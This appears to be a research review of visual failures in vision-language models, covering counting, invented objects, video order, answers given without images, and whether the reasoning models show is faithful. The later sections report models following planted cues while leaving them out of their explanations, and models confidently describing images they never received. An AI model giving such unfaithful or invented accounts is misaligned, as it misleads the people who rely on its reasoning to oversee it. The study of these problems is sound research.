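*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A little over half of the questions include an image. All 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change names, layout or other surface details but not the difficulty.

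Each model answered every question six times, which let the researchers estimate how often it would be right every time as well as how often it would be right once. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on this stricter measure. The family score multiplies the figures for the four questions, so one shaky question brings down the whole family.

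The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the family score. Their family scores ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is inevitable because the family score requires 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a family score of about 70%. Its actual score was much higher because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

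The researchers kept questions that some model had already failed, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. At least one of five models available in spring 2026 had to get each seed question wrong at least once in four tries, and the variants went through a similar filter. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were finished.

The researchers also filtered the seeds by human performance, but in the opposite direction. They had four people try each seed and dropped those that fewer than three solved. People answered 90.8% of the remaining seeds correctly, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. There is no human figure for the family score because people answered only the seeds, and only once.

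Different tasks were hard for people and for models. On the full set of 315 candidate seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the final seeds, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. An AI judge classed about 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second judge from another company put the share at 72%. The two largest groups of errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%).

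Extra reasoning did little to reduce most of these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its family score on mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across the 18 models, higher effort added an average of 1.9 points on counting objects and 13.1 on spatial reasoning. One possible explanation for the small gains is that in models such as Gemma 3, the image's activations stay fixed once the model starts writing, so further text cannot add a detail missing from them. The larger gain on spatial reasoning suggests that the activations held some of the needed information, but that the models did not use it well at lower effort.

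### Counting

In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested models on plain shapes so that the models could not guess from context. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes the tasks: count how often two jagged lines cross, name the letter inside a red circle, follow a coloured path on a subway map, and say whether circles overlap or merely come close. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did considerably worse than people.

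*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that counting tended to break down beyond about five objects, which is roughly the most people can take in at a glance without counting. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes this to the vision encoder's training on images and captions, which teaches it almost nothing about exact numbers. For example, the caption "some birds" fits a picture of six birds as well as one of nine. The same paper cites a test on still images in which models counted reliably as long as all the shapes were of one type.

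The best models are no longer "blind". GPT-6.2 Astra had a family score of 90.2% on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which include counting, colours, charts and text in images. But other tasks remained very hard in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 17 kinds of visual puzzle, many of them about counting, with five examples of each. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the models ever counted a set of tangled loops correctly, while the people always did. Five examples per puzzle give only a rough figure, and newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5.5's family score on *Humanity's First Exam* was 51.7%, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

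Of the 303 cases in which a model failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam* by miscounting, 173 were near misses, mostly off by one. A model could make such an error by going through the objects individually and skipping one, or by estimating the quantity without representing any object separately, so we can't tell from the wrong count alone which it did.

Counting tests reveal more about a model's mistakes when they ask for more than a number. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) has models place a tag on each object as they count. It records each model's counting range, the largest number of objects up to which the model gives the exact answer at least 80% of the time. It also sorts the tagging mistakes, which include missed objects, objects tagged twice and tags on empty background. Double tags tend to occur in tight clusters. Tags on empty background sometimes follow a run of evenly spaced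 points across the picture, which suggests that the model is continuing a pattern in its own coordinates and no longer following the objects.

The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that leading models often match or beat specialised counting systems when they have to locate the objects first. This agrees with what Haputhanthri and colleagues found when they trained a model to write out each object's coordinates. The survey also cites evidence that models are consistently overconfident in their counts, so people cannot rely on them to flag doubtful ones.

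### Combined features and spatial relations

Tests of binding build on an old method from psychology. People quickly find a red letter among green ones however many letters there are, but when only the combination of colour and shape distinguishes the target, they slow down as letters are added. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) reports that earlier work found a similar effect in vision-language models. Experiments that alter a network's activations are better able than behavioural tests to explain why the extra letters interfere.

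*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes existence errors from binding failures. A model makes an existence error when it reports a dog in a picture without one. In a binding failure, it recognizes every feature but combines them wrongly, for example by swapping the colours of two shapes. The distinction matters for interpreting behavioural tests because most tests of invented content measure existence errors.

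One family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam* comes close to a binding test. Models had to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The correct answer was green, yellow, white, blue, blue, and models from several companies got it wrong. A model could fail by attaching a colour to the wrong letter or by miscounting the letters, so the family tests binding and counting together.

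Results on spatial relations depend heavily on the kind of question. On the spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra had a family score of 84.0%, and the slightly newer GPT-6.2 Astra had 90.1%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks questions whose answers people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and excludes any that an enlarged crop of the picture would settle. On its physical and spatial part, GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, while people scored 94.9%.

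*Humanity's Sixth Sense* included a question only if people agreed on the answer, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts survived three rounds of review. This selection raised the human score, but is unlikely to have raised it by 40 points. The questions were meant to test inference, yet Guo and colleagues classed 53% of the failures as perceptual. In questions about whether an action was possible, 62% of the failures came from misjudging size or fit. Only 5% of all failures came from faulty logic applied to correctly perceived facts.

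### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers usually measure invented objects in captions with CHAIR, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains in a survey of the field. Software extracts the objects named in each caption and compares them with a list that people made for the picture. It then computes two rates:

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIRᵢ = invented object mentions / all object mentions

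CHAIRₛ is the share of captions that contain an invented object, and CHAIRᵢ is the share of named objects that are invented. If a model writes ten captions that name eight objects each, and four of the captions contain one invented object, CHAIRₛ is 40% and CHAIRᵢ is 4/80, or 5%. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the model is asked for a detailed description of each of 500 photographs from the public COCO collection.

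CHAIR counts a real object as invented if the human labellers left it off the comparison list, so researchers often also compute CHAIR for human-written captions to see how much of the score is noise. CHAIR also favours short captions, because a model that names only the obvious objects has few chances to be wrong.

POPE's yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present avoid free text altogether. Some of them name absent objects that are common or that often appear alongside the objects shown. A model can answer all these questions correctly and still invent objects when it writes freely. OPOPE, a variant that *Tell Models Where to Deviate* uses, checks whether the model's caption mentions each sampled object. It combines precision P, the share of mentioned objects that are present, with recall R, the share of present objects that the caption mentions:

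F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β = 0.2

F gives recall little weight, because a truthful caption doesn't have to name everything in view. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F of 0.87.

These measures are less informative about current models than their popularity suggests. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) still reports CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both released in 2023. With its method for reducing invention, 10.0% of object mentions were still invented for LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2% for InstructBLIP. According to Ross and colleagues, the best reported POPE score had reached 91.0% by late 2025, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

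Ross and colleagues made the task harder by showing two pictures and asking which objects from a list appear in both. They took or rendered all the pictures themselves, so none could have been in a model's training data. Models recognized the objects well in single pictures. With two pictures, GPT-4o, the best model tested, gave exactly the right set of shared objects only 35% of the time, and about 1% when each picture held 8 to 16 objects. GPT-4o is now old, so the contrast between one picture and two is more informative than the scores.

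The researchers attribute many of the errors to hallucination and report that models named at least one wrong object up to 53% of the time. But their hallucination rate counts every chosen object that is not in both pictures. If a vase is only in the left picture and the model lists it as shared, it counts as hallucinated, even though the model may have seen it correctly. Some of these errors are therefore failures to track which picture an object was in, which is closer to a binding error than to inventing an object.

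### The order of events in video

Video captions contain many more errors than single-image tests would suggest. In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 500 videos lasting from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. Five people then judged every sentence. Depending on the model, 86% to 94% of the captions contained at least one wrong sentence.

That range understates the differences between the models, because longer captions have more chances to contain an error. InternVL3.5 had the lowest share of flawed captions, 85.6%, but it wrote only about 11 sentences per video, and on average 39.5% of the sentences in a caption were wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 91.1% of its captions, but it wrote about 19 sentences per video, and on average 24.1% of them were wrong. The error rate per sentence is more useful for deciding how far to trust a description.

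The annotators also marked the wrong words and sorted the errors into ten types. A substantial share of the errors concerned actions, their order or how often they happened. When models had to find the wrong sentences, larger versions of a model improved more on errors visible in a single frame than on errors about time. Gemini 3 Flash was the best checker, but even with sound it caught only 39.9% of the wrong sentences in an average caption. On its own captions, its combined score for precision and recall fell by nearly half.

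Models sometimes get the order of events wrong because they guess at moments missing from the frames they received. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this by changing the frames while keeping the video and the question the same. In one example, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in the early frames, and the lamp is on and the notebook open in the late ones. These four frames show that both changes happened but not which came first. Another set of four includes the moments in between, which settle the order. The benchmark contains 579 families of frame sets like these, built from real videos, and the model always has the option of answering that the order is unclear.

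When the frames made the order of the actions clear, the best open-weight models were nearly as accurate as three closed models (two Gemini and one GPT). When the order was unclear, the best open-weight model correctly said so 83% of the time, and only one other open-weight model exceeded 70%, while all three closed models reached at least 90%. The open-weight models mostly answered "unclear" when the frames showed neither action. When the frames showed evidence of even one, they usually chose an order, despite instructions not to assume that an unseen action had happened or rely on typical routines.

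Feng and colleagues also found that these unsupported answers matched the true order more often than chance. A model can guess well because people usually switch on the lamp before opening a notebook. An ordinary two-choice test would give that guess the same credit as an answer based on seeing the order. Versions that reasoned in writing before answering did better, mainly because they distinguished sufficient frames from insufficient ones more accurately, not because they became more cautious in general.

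Shuffling the frames also indicates how much models use their order. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling lowered the accuracy of three open models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points, while removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered it by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points. Shuffling had a small effect partly because some questions were only about whether an event was visible. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since the models scored only about 31%, 21% and 25% with all frames in order on the questions used for the removal test.

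The wording of captions can also distort such tests. When given no video, the two models tested in *From Vision to Language* (2026) strongly preferred captions containing "before" to those containing "after". A test in which the correct caption usually contained "before" would therefore overstate how well these models follow the order of events.

### Questions without the picture

Removing the image shows how a model answers from text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images that were not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows. They call a confident answer in these cases a mirage. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirages more than 60% of the time on average across 20 subject areas. With no image attached, Gemini 3 Pro claimed to read a Texas license plate and to count exactly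 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with supporting detail.

GPT-5 also served as the judge. It counted an answer as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a one-word answer counted the same as a full invented radiology report. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat applications than through the APIs used for the test, unless the message said that it had an attachment. The danger is therefore probably greatest in automated systems, where an upload can fail without anyone noticing.

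*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates, between 57.3% and 75.0%, in 14 models. It uses a broader definition, which covers any confident answer given without relevant visual evidence, including answers to questions paired with an unrelated or blank picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of this behaviour in model activations.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They define a mirage score as

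accuracy without images / accuracy with images

and report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This overstates what models can work out from the text, because the ratio counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% without images and 80% with them on questions with four options. The ratio is 75%. Random guessing would earn 25%, and subtracting that from both figures gives 35/55, or 64%. The distortion is worse for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. There the same two scores give 10/30, or 33%, and a model that tossed a coin whenever the image was missing would still get a mirage score of 62.5%.

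The published counts for GPT-5.1 are enough to make this correction on three of the benchmarks. The last column below subtracts chance accuracy from both scores, assuming four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the others.

| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
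| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

GPT-5.1 kept about half of its above-chance accuracy without any images. That share is smaller than the headline figure, but it is still a serious problem for benchmarks meant to measure vision.

The same problem affects the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, which is to drop every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions. If the three had guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so lucky guesses could account for much of the removal. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4%, below chance, on the remaining MicroVQA questions. The models had all answered these questions wrongly from the text alone, and a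 model that keeps relying on the text will keep getting them wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the public part of a benchmark called ReXVQA. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Since it couldn't see the X-rays, it must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. This is strong evidence against the benchmark, but it doesn't show who is better at radiology, because the radiologists had no such training.

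GPT-5.1 mostly scored lower when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had a picture draws on patterns it does not use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they inferred this from behaviour and did not observe the mechanism. Asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of the guessable questions that a benchmark designer wants to screen out. The descriptions that models wrote without a picture also looked no different from those written with one, which raises the question of whether written reasoning reliably shows how a model reached its answer.

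Well-made tests are much harder to answer without seeing the images or videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* requires free-form answers, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos. It still answered 11.7% of the video questions correctly, compared with 2.4% of the image questions. Most of these correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, where the model picked one and invented details to support it.

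### One picture out of several

A model given several images may also use only one of them. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that include questions about several images. Two AI models did most of the checking, and people resolved their disagreements. One image or the question alone was enough to answer 24.2% of the questions. With mislabelled, ambiguous and duplicate questions included, 32.8% did not test what they were supposed to.

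The researchers then measured how much a single image contributes. They replaced the other images with plain gray, tested each image in turn, and computed

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

This formula subtracts the text-only score from both parts, so lucky guesses largely cancel out, unlike in the mirage score. If a model scores 40% from the text alone and 60% with all images, a ρ of 0.78 means that it scores about 56% with one image. Across 23 open models, the median ρ was 0.78 on the flawed questions and 0.18 on the sound ones. A gap was expected, because questions were classed as flawed when one image or the text was enough to answer them. The result mainly confirms that the sorting worked and shows how much a benchmark full of flawed questions can inflate a score.

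When three models with 7 to 9 billion weights wrongly answered questions that need several images, they tended to answer as if they had seen only one, even though they could see them all. Cho and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the answers the same model gave when it could see only a single image. Between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers matched one of these. A wrong option picked at random would match 46% to 53% of the time, because a question with several images can produce several one-image answers. The gap widened to between 30 and 41 points when Cho and colleagues excluded questions with only two options, where a random wrong pick is always the same as the model's wrong answer.

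Larger models do better but have not solved the task. On the 400 questions that were hardest for open models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.9%. Training may be part of the cause, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer equally whether the model combined the images or got it by luck from just one. Cho and colleagues instead gave more weight to the words in a response that no single image could explain. With the same training data, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 40.7% to 46.7% on their benchmark, while the best of five existing methods reached 43.6%. The advantage was largest when all the images were visible, as expected if the model had learned to combine them.

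## Whether the reasoning a model shows is the reasoning it used

Many vision-language models reason in steps before they answer, and users can often read those steps. If the steps showed how the model reached its answer, people could oversee the model by reading them, without interpreting its activations. But models also write detailed reasoning about images they were never given, so the steps need testing before anyone relies on them.

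### Text, crops and latent tokens

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is ordinary text. A model asked whether a photograph shows more cups than plates might write "There are four cups and three plates" before answering "yes". These words become part of the input for its answer.

Some models mix text with operations on the image. The model writes a command to crop or enlarge part of the picture, software carries it out, and the model receives the result as new visual tokens. A crop can supply detail that the original visual tokens had lost. People can also look at the crop.

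Latent tokens are much harder to inspect. In latent visual reasoning, the model does not pick a word-piece but takes its last activation itself as the next input. It does this for a fixed number of steps, typically 6 to 12 according to Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, and then returns to words. The order is

image and question → start marker → z₁, …, z_K → end marker → answer

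where each z is one latent token. The attraction is that a vector of several thousand numbers can hold spatial detail that is hard to put into words.

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, tried to read such tokens as words. They took 376 latent tokens from a version of Gemma 3 12B and applied the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary. The highest-scoring entry was always an opening angle bracket, the first character of the end marker. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained on the tokens' vectors, identified with 99.9% accuracy which kind of visual task the model was doing. The tokens contained some information about the input, but not as words a person could follow.

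### Faithful steps and correct steps

Reasoning is faithful if the stated steps are the ones that determined the answer, and correct if the steps and the answer are true. Suppose a model is asked whether an image of four cups and three plates shows more cups than plates. If it states the right counts but answers "yes" only because that was the usual answer to such questions in training, its reasoning is correct but unfaithful. If it miscounts the cups as two and answers "no" for that reason, its reasoning is faithful but incorrect.

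Many papers also call a step faithful if it matches the image. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), which uses the word this way, reports that models sometimes reached the right answer after steps that misdescribed the picture, and the wrong answer after steps that described it accurately. Comparing the steps with the picture therefore cannot show whether the steps determined the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the picture, the prompt or the steps and see what happens to the answer.

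### Pairs of almost identical pictures

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 3,000 pairs of photographs. One picture in each pair is an edited copy of the other, with objects recoloured, moved or removed. Such pairs help to distinguish what a model sees in an image from what it guesses from language patterns. A model can guess that a dining table has plates on it, but it has no similar basis for guessing that one particular chair has turned green.

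For the 2,000 pairs of pictures with a single difference, Lv and colleagues asked the models whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model that answered "yes" to both contradicted itself. Claude 4.5 Haiku did this on 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones, and GPT-4o did it on 5.0% and 22.8%. The researchers suggest that these models tend to agree with whatever the question implies when the visual evidence is weak.

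The contradiction rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that consistently judged every pair identical would never contradict itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones only because the model missed more of the differences. It called 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard pairs the same.

The other 1,000 pairs have two to five differences. Each model first gave the number of differences it found and then had to describe that many. GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model, scored 92.5% for detecting differences, but only 58.3% of its descriptions matched a real edit. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3%. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", but the scores don't establish that the models lie. A model can detect that two pictures differ without identifying what changed, and one that overcounts has to describe differences that don't exist. The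 second score also measures only whether descriptions are correct, not whether they determined an answer.

The researchers compared the models' attention with their text and identified two kinds of failure. In perceptual blindness, the model attends little to the changed region and guesses. In what they call perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. In one example, the model attends to food that differs between the two pictures but describes the pictures as identical.

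Dissociation would be the more serious problem for oversight, because the text would contradict information the model had encoded. But attention only shows where a model takes information from. The visual tokens for the food may not have encoded the detail that changed, so the model could have been "blind" to it even while attending to the right place.

Lv and colleagues also found that attention to the image declined as the reasoning grew longer. Some decline is expected because attention is also spread over each new word. Their remedy, SAGE, increases attention to the image and makes two other adjustments while the model writes. It raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions that matched a real edit from 29.5% to only 33.7%.

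### Marks that endorse a wrong answer

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by planting a cue, because they know what they changed. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed models drawings of coloured polygons and asked, for example, what colour the eight-sided one was. They then added marks to the image that suggested a wrong answer, such as red for a purple polygon, without changing the polygon.

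The test used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without the marks. With the marks, it chose the wrong answer the marks indicated in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its reasoning did not mention them. In one, it reported that the purple polygon was red. A reader would think the model had misjudged the colour and would have no reason to suspect that the marks had influenced its answer.

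The researchers next added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong answer. The model now followed the cues in 49 of the 50 scenes. In those 49 explanations, it mentioned only the hint in 35, only the marks in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. A developer who tracked only how often the model followed the cues without mentioning either would see what looked like a large improvement, although the model made more errors. The marks were missing from 41 explanations, and the experiment cannot show whether the model failed to recognize them as an endorsement or recognized them and left them out.

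Asking the model to disclose more did not make it more accurate. On 40 matched scenes with both cues, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to give its visual evidence first and to mention any cues. The number of errors in which it mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but it still chose the endorsed answer in 39 of the 40 scenes. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same instruction.

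Newer commercial models varied a lot in how often they followed the cues and whether they mentioned them. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them on none of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. These samples are too small, and the test conditions too different, to rank the models. The results do show that a current model may follow a cue without mentioning it on one task and not follow it at all on another.

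Some researchers test faithfulness by replacing a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found a problem with this method. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the beginning of its response:

| Supplied beginning | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning from the run with cues | 3 |
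| Its reasoning from a run without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the run without cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The bare answer helped the model even more than the reasoning from the run without cues, which also seems to help a great deal. The model adopted all 50 suggested answers, including the wrong ones. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model followed the argument, because it may only have copied the conclusion. But removing the answer from the reasoning left mostly general remarks about strategy, so a more informative argument might still have had some effect.

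### Tying the reasoning to the picture

A model may show crops of an image in its reasoning without relying on them much for its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models' answers hardly changed when researchers altered the visual steps, but changed considerably when they altered the text. It attributes this to the reward used in training, which encouraged models to include image content without checking whether the content was right, so cropping an irrelevant corner earned as much reward as cropping the relevant object.

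*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes training meant to make a model use the relevant part of the picture. Before it reasons, the model produces a special marker called Focus. Boxes on the training images show which regions matter for the question. If s is the share of the marker's attention that falls on the visual tokens inside those boxes, the extra loss is

L = −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

This is lowest when s is 0.8, so training pushes the marker to put 80% of its attention on the relevant regions.

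A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The software masks the marked regions and computes how the model's probabilities for each word of its response change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability of each possible next word-piece with the full picture and q is its probability with the masked one. Suppose that "purple" has a probability of 0.9 with the picture and 0.3 without the relevant region, and treat all other word-pieces as one alternative. Then D is about 0.79. For a word such as "therefore", whose probability might go from 0.95 to 0.94, D is about 0.001. Words with a high D depend on the masked region. The model earns an extra reward if its answer is correct and it attends to the image more than twice as strongly at those words as at the others.

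Training used 19,200 examples. On seven benchmarks, mostly math problems with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose from 45.5 to 51.3, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 47.9. The 3-billion-weight version's average rose from 38.8 to 43.9, compared with 39.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On DynaMath, which counts a question as correct only if the model solves all ten visual variants, the larger model's score rose from 20.4 to 26.8.

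These scores measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness. The DynaMath result suggests that the model relied more on what each picture showed, because one memorized answer would rarely fit all ten variants. The masking step tests which words depend on the image, but the training rewards the model for attention at those words, and a model could attend more to a region without using it better. A planted-cue test before and after this training would show more clearly whether the model's explanations had become more faithful.

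### Replacing the latent tokens

Developers usually train latent tokens in two stages. The model first learns to produce vectors that match those of a helper image, often a crop of the region relevant to the question. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers without directly checking the latent tokens. Developers hoped the tokens would work as a visual sketchpad. Accuracy did improve, but that alone does not show that the contents of the tokens caused the improvement.

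Viveiros and colleagues let four such models generate their latent tokens, then replaced the tokens with uninformative ones before the model answered. The replacements were random noise, zeros or vectors from a region of an unrelated picture. In another test, they skipped the latent steps entirely. The table gives accuracy in percent on VisCoT, a set of questions with marked image regions that supplied training data for all of these models except ILVR.

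| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| From an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| From the correct helper image | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Accuracy barely depended on what the latent tokens contained. On two other benchmarks, at least one uninformative replacement kept each model within two points of its normal accuracy. Some replacements caused large drops. Replacing the tokens with zeros cut the VisCoT accuracy of an earlier training stage of Monet from 76% to 41%, but leaving the tokens out gave 78%. The zeros probably disrupted the model because its training had never included such inputs, not because it needed the information they replaced.

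*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results when all of Monet's latent tokens were set to the same vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5% on V*, which tests how well a model finds small details, and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two other benchmarks.

In all these experiments, the model still had the picture, so it might have used its latent tokens normally and relied on the picture only when they became useless. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether the tokens held enough information to answer questions without the picture. They wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the same image regions as the original questions, but about different properties of the objects. With the picture, Monet answered 76.67% correctly. With only the latent tokens, it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question. The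 test was small, and a token that encodes an object's colour need not encode its shape, but the tokens clearly could not replace the image region.

### What the boundary markers contribute

If the contents matter so little, the higher accuracy needs another explanation. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the markers at the start and end of the latent steps could explain it. They built a model, MVH, and trained its latent tokens on explicit visual targets to give any visual memory a good chance of appearing. They compared it with ILVR and Monet, each at two stages of training.

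Changing the contents of the latent tokens moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six settings. The researchers then blanked out the image and inserted latent tokens that the model had produced with the image present. In one MVH setting, accuracy was 84.5% with the image, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with the inserted tokens. The tokens recovered (27.6 − 22.8) / (84.5 − 22.8), or about 7.8%, of the accuracy lost without the image. This estimate comes from a small set of questions.

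Guo, Chen and colleagues next took the questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but missed when they removed the tokens and markers. Keeping the two markers with nothing between them preserved 78% to 100% of these gains in most MVH and ILVR settings. Some of the questions were probably borderline cases that any small change could tip, which would inflate the figure. But the result agrees with the other experiments and suggests that the markers may switch the model into a way of answering that it learned in training, whatever lies between them. The model's attention to the image was also narrower during the latent steps than while it wrote its answer, which may also help.

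Training data may explain why the contents of the latent tokens go unused. A helper image that is just a crop of the picture adds little that the model cannot get from the full picture. Viveiros and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining LanteRn with the relevant region masked in the picture but visible in the helper image. The retrained model was 75% accurate with latent tokens from the correct helper image and 59% to 61% accurate with uninformative tokens.

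They also trained a model on puzzles about rotating shapes, where the helper image showed the rotation. It scored 86% with tokens from the correct helper image but only 33% with tokens it generated itself, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Models can therefore learn to use latent tokens when they need the information in them, but this one could not generate good enough tokens.

Li, Chen and colleagues proposed describing the visual steps in words instead. Their model, CapImagine, was trained on text descriptions of the helper images in Monet's training data and beat Monet by 4.0% on HR-Bench-8K, a test with very large images. People can read CapImagine's steps, but the steps may still be unfaithful in the ways that planted cues reveal.

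### Evidence that latent tokens follow the image

Li, Gao and colleagues reported contrary evidence in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (July 2026), which trained latent tokens without helper images. Their method, AMVL, shows the model the correct answer while it learns which latent tokens would be useful, and also trains it to produce similar tokens from the picture and question alone. They then masked small parts of the image and measured how much each token changed. For questions about the colour of a motorcycle or a comb, the tokens changed most when the mask covered the object or its edges. The tokens also differed from one another, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues had found that older models' tokens became nearly identical.

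These results show that the image affects the latent tokens, but not that the tokens affect the answer. The only evidence on whether they do comes from a test that added random noise to the tokens. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 84.29% to 82.20% on V* and from 68.50% to 67.62% on HR-Bench-8K. Li, Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust, but accuracy would also change little if the model hardly used the tokens.

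Xiao and colleagues tested whether latent tokens depend on the image and whether the answer depends on the latent tokens. They edited pictures so that the correct answer changed in 81% to 86% of cases, but a standard latent model changed its answer in only 6% to 13%, and its latent tokens hardly changed. The model still had the edited picture in its input, so the latent tokens cannot be the only reason its answers rarely changed. The researchers then trained a version called ReaLVR, whose latent tokens had to resemble the relevant part of the image more than parts of other images. Replacing the eight latent tokens that received the most attention from the answer lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59, compared with a drop of 0.04 for the standard model. ReaLVR's answers therefore depend somewhat on its latent tokens, although the drop alone does not show that those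 tokens carried the visual evidence.

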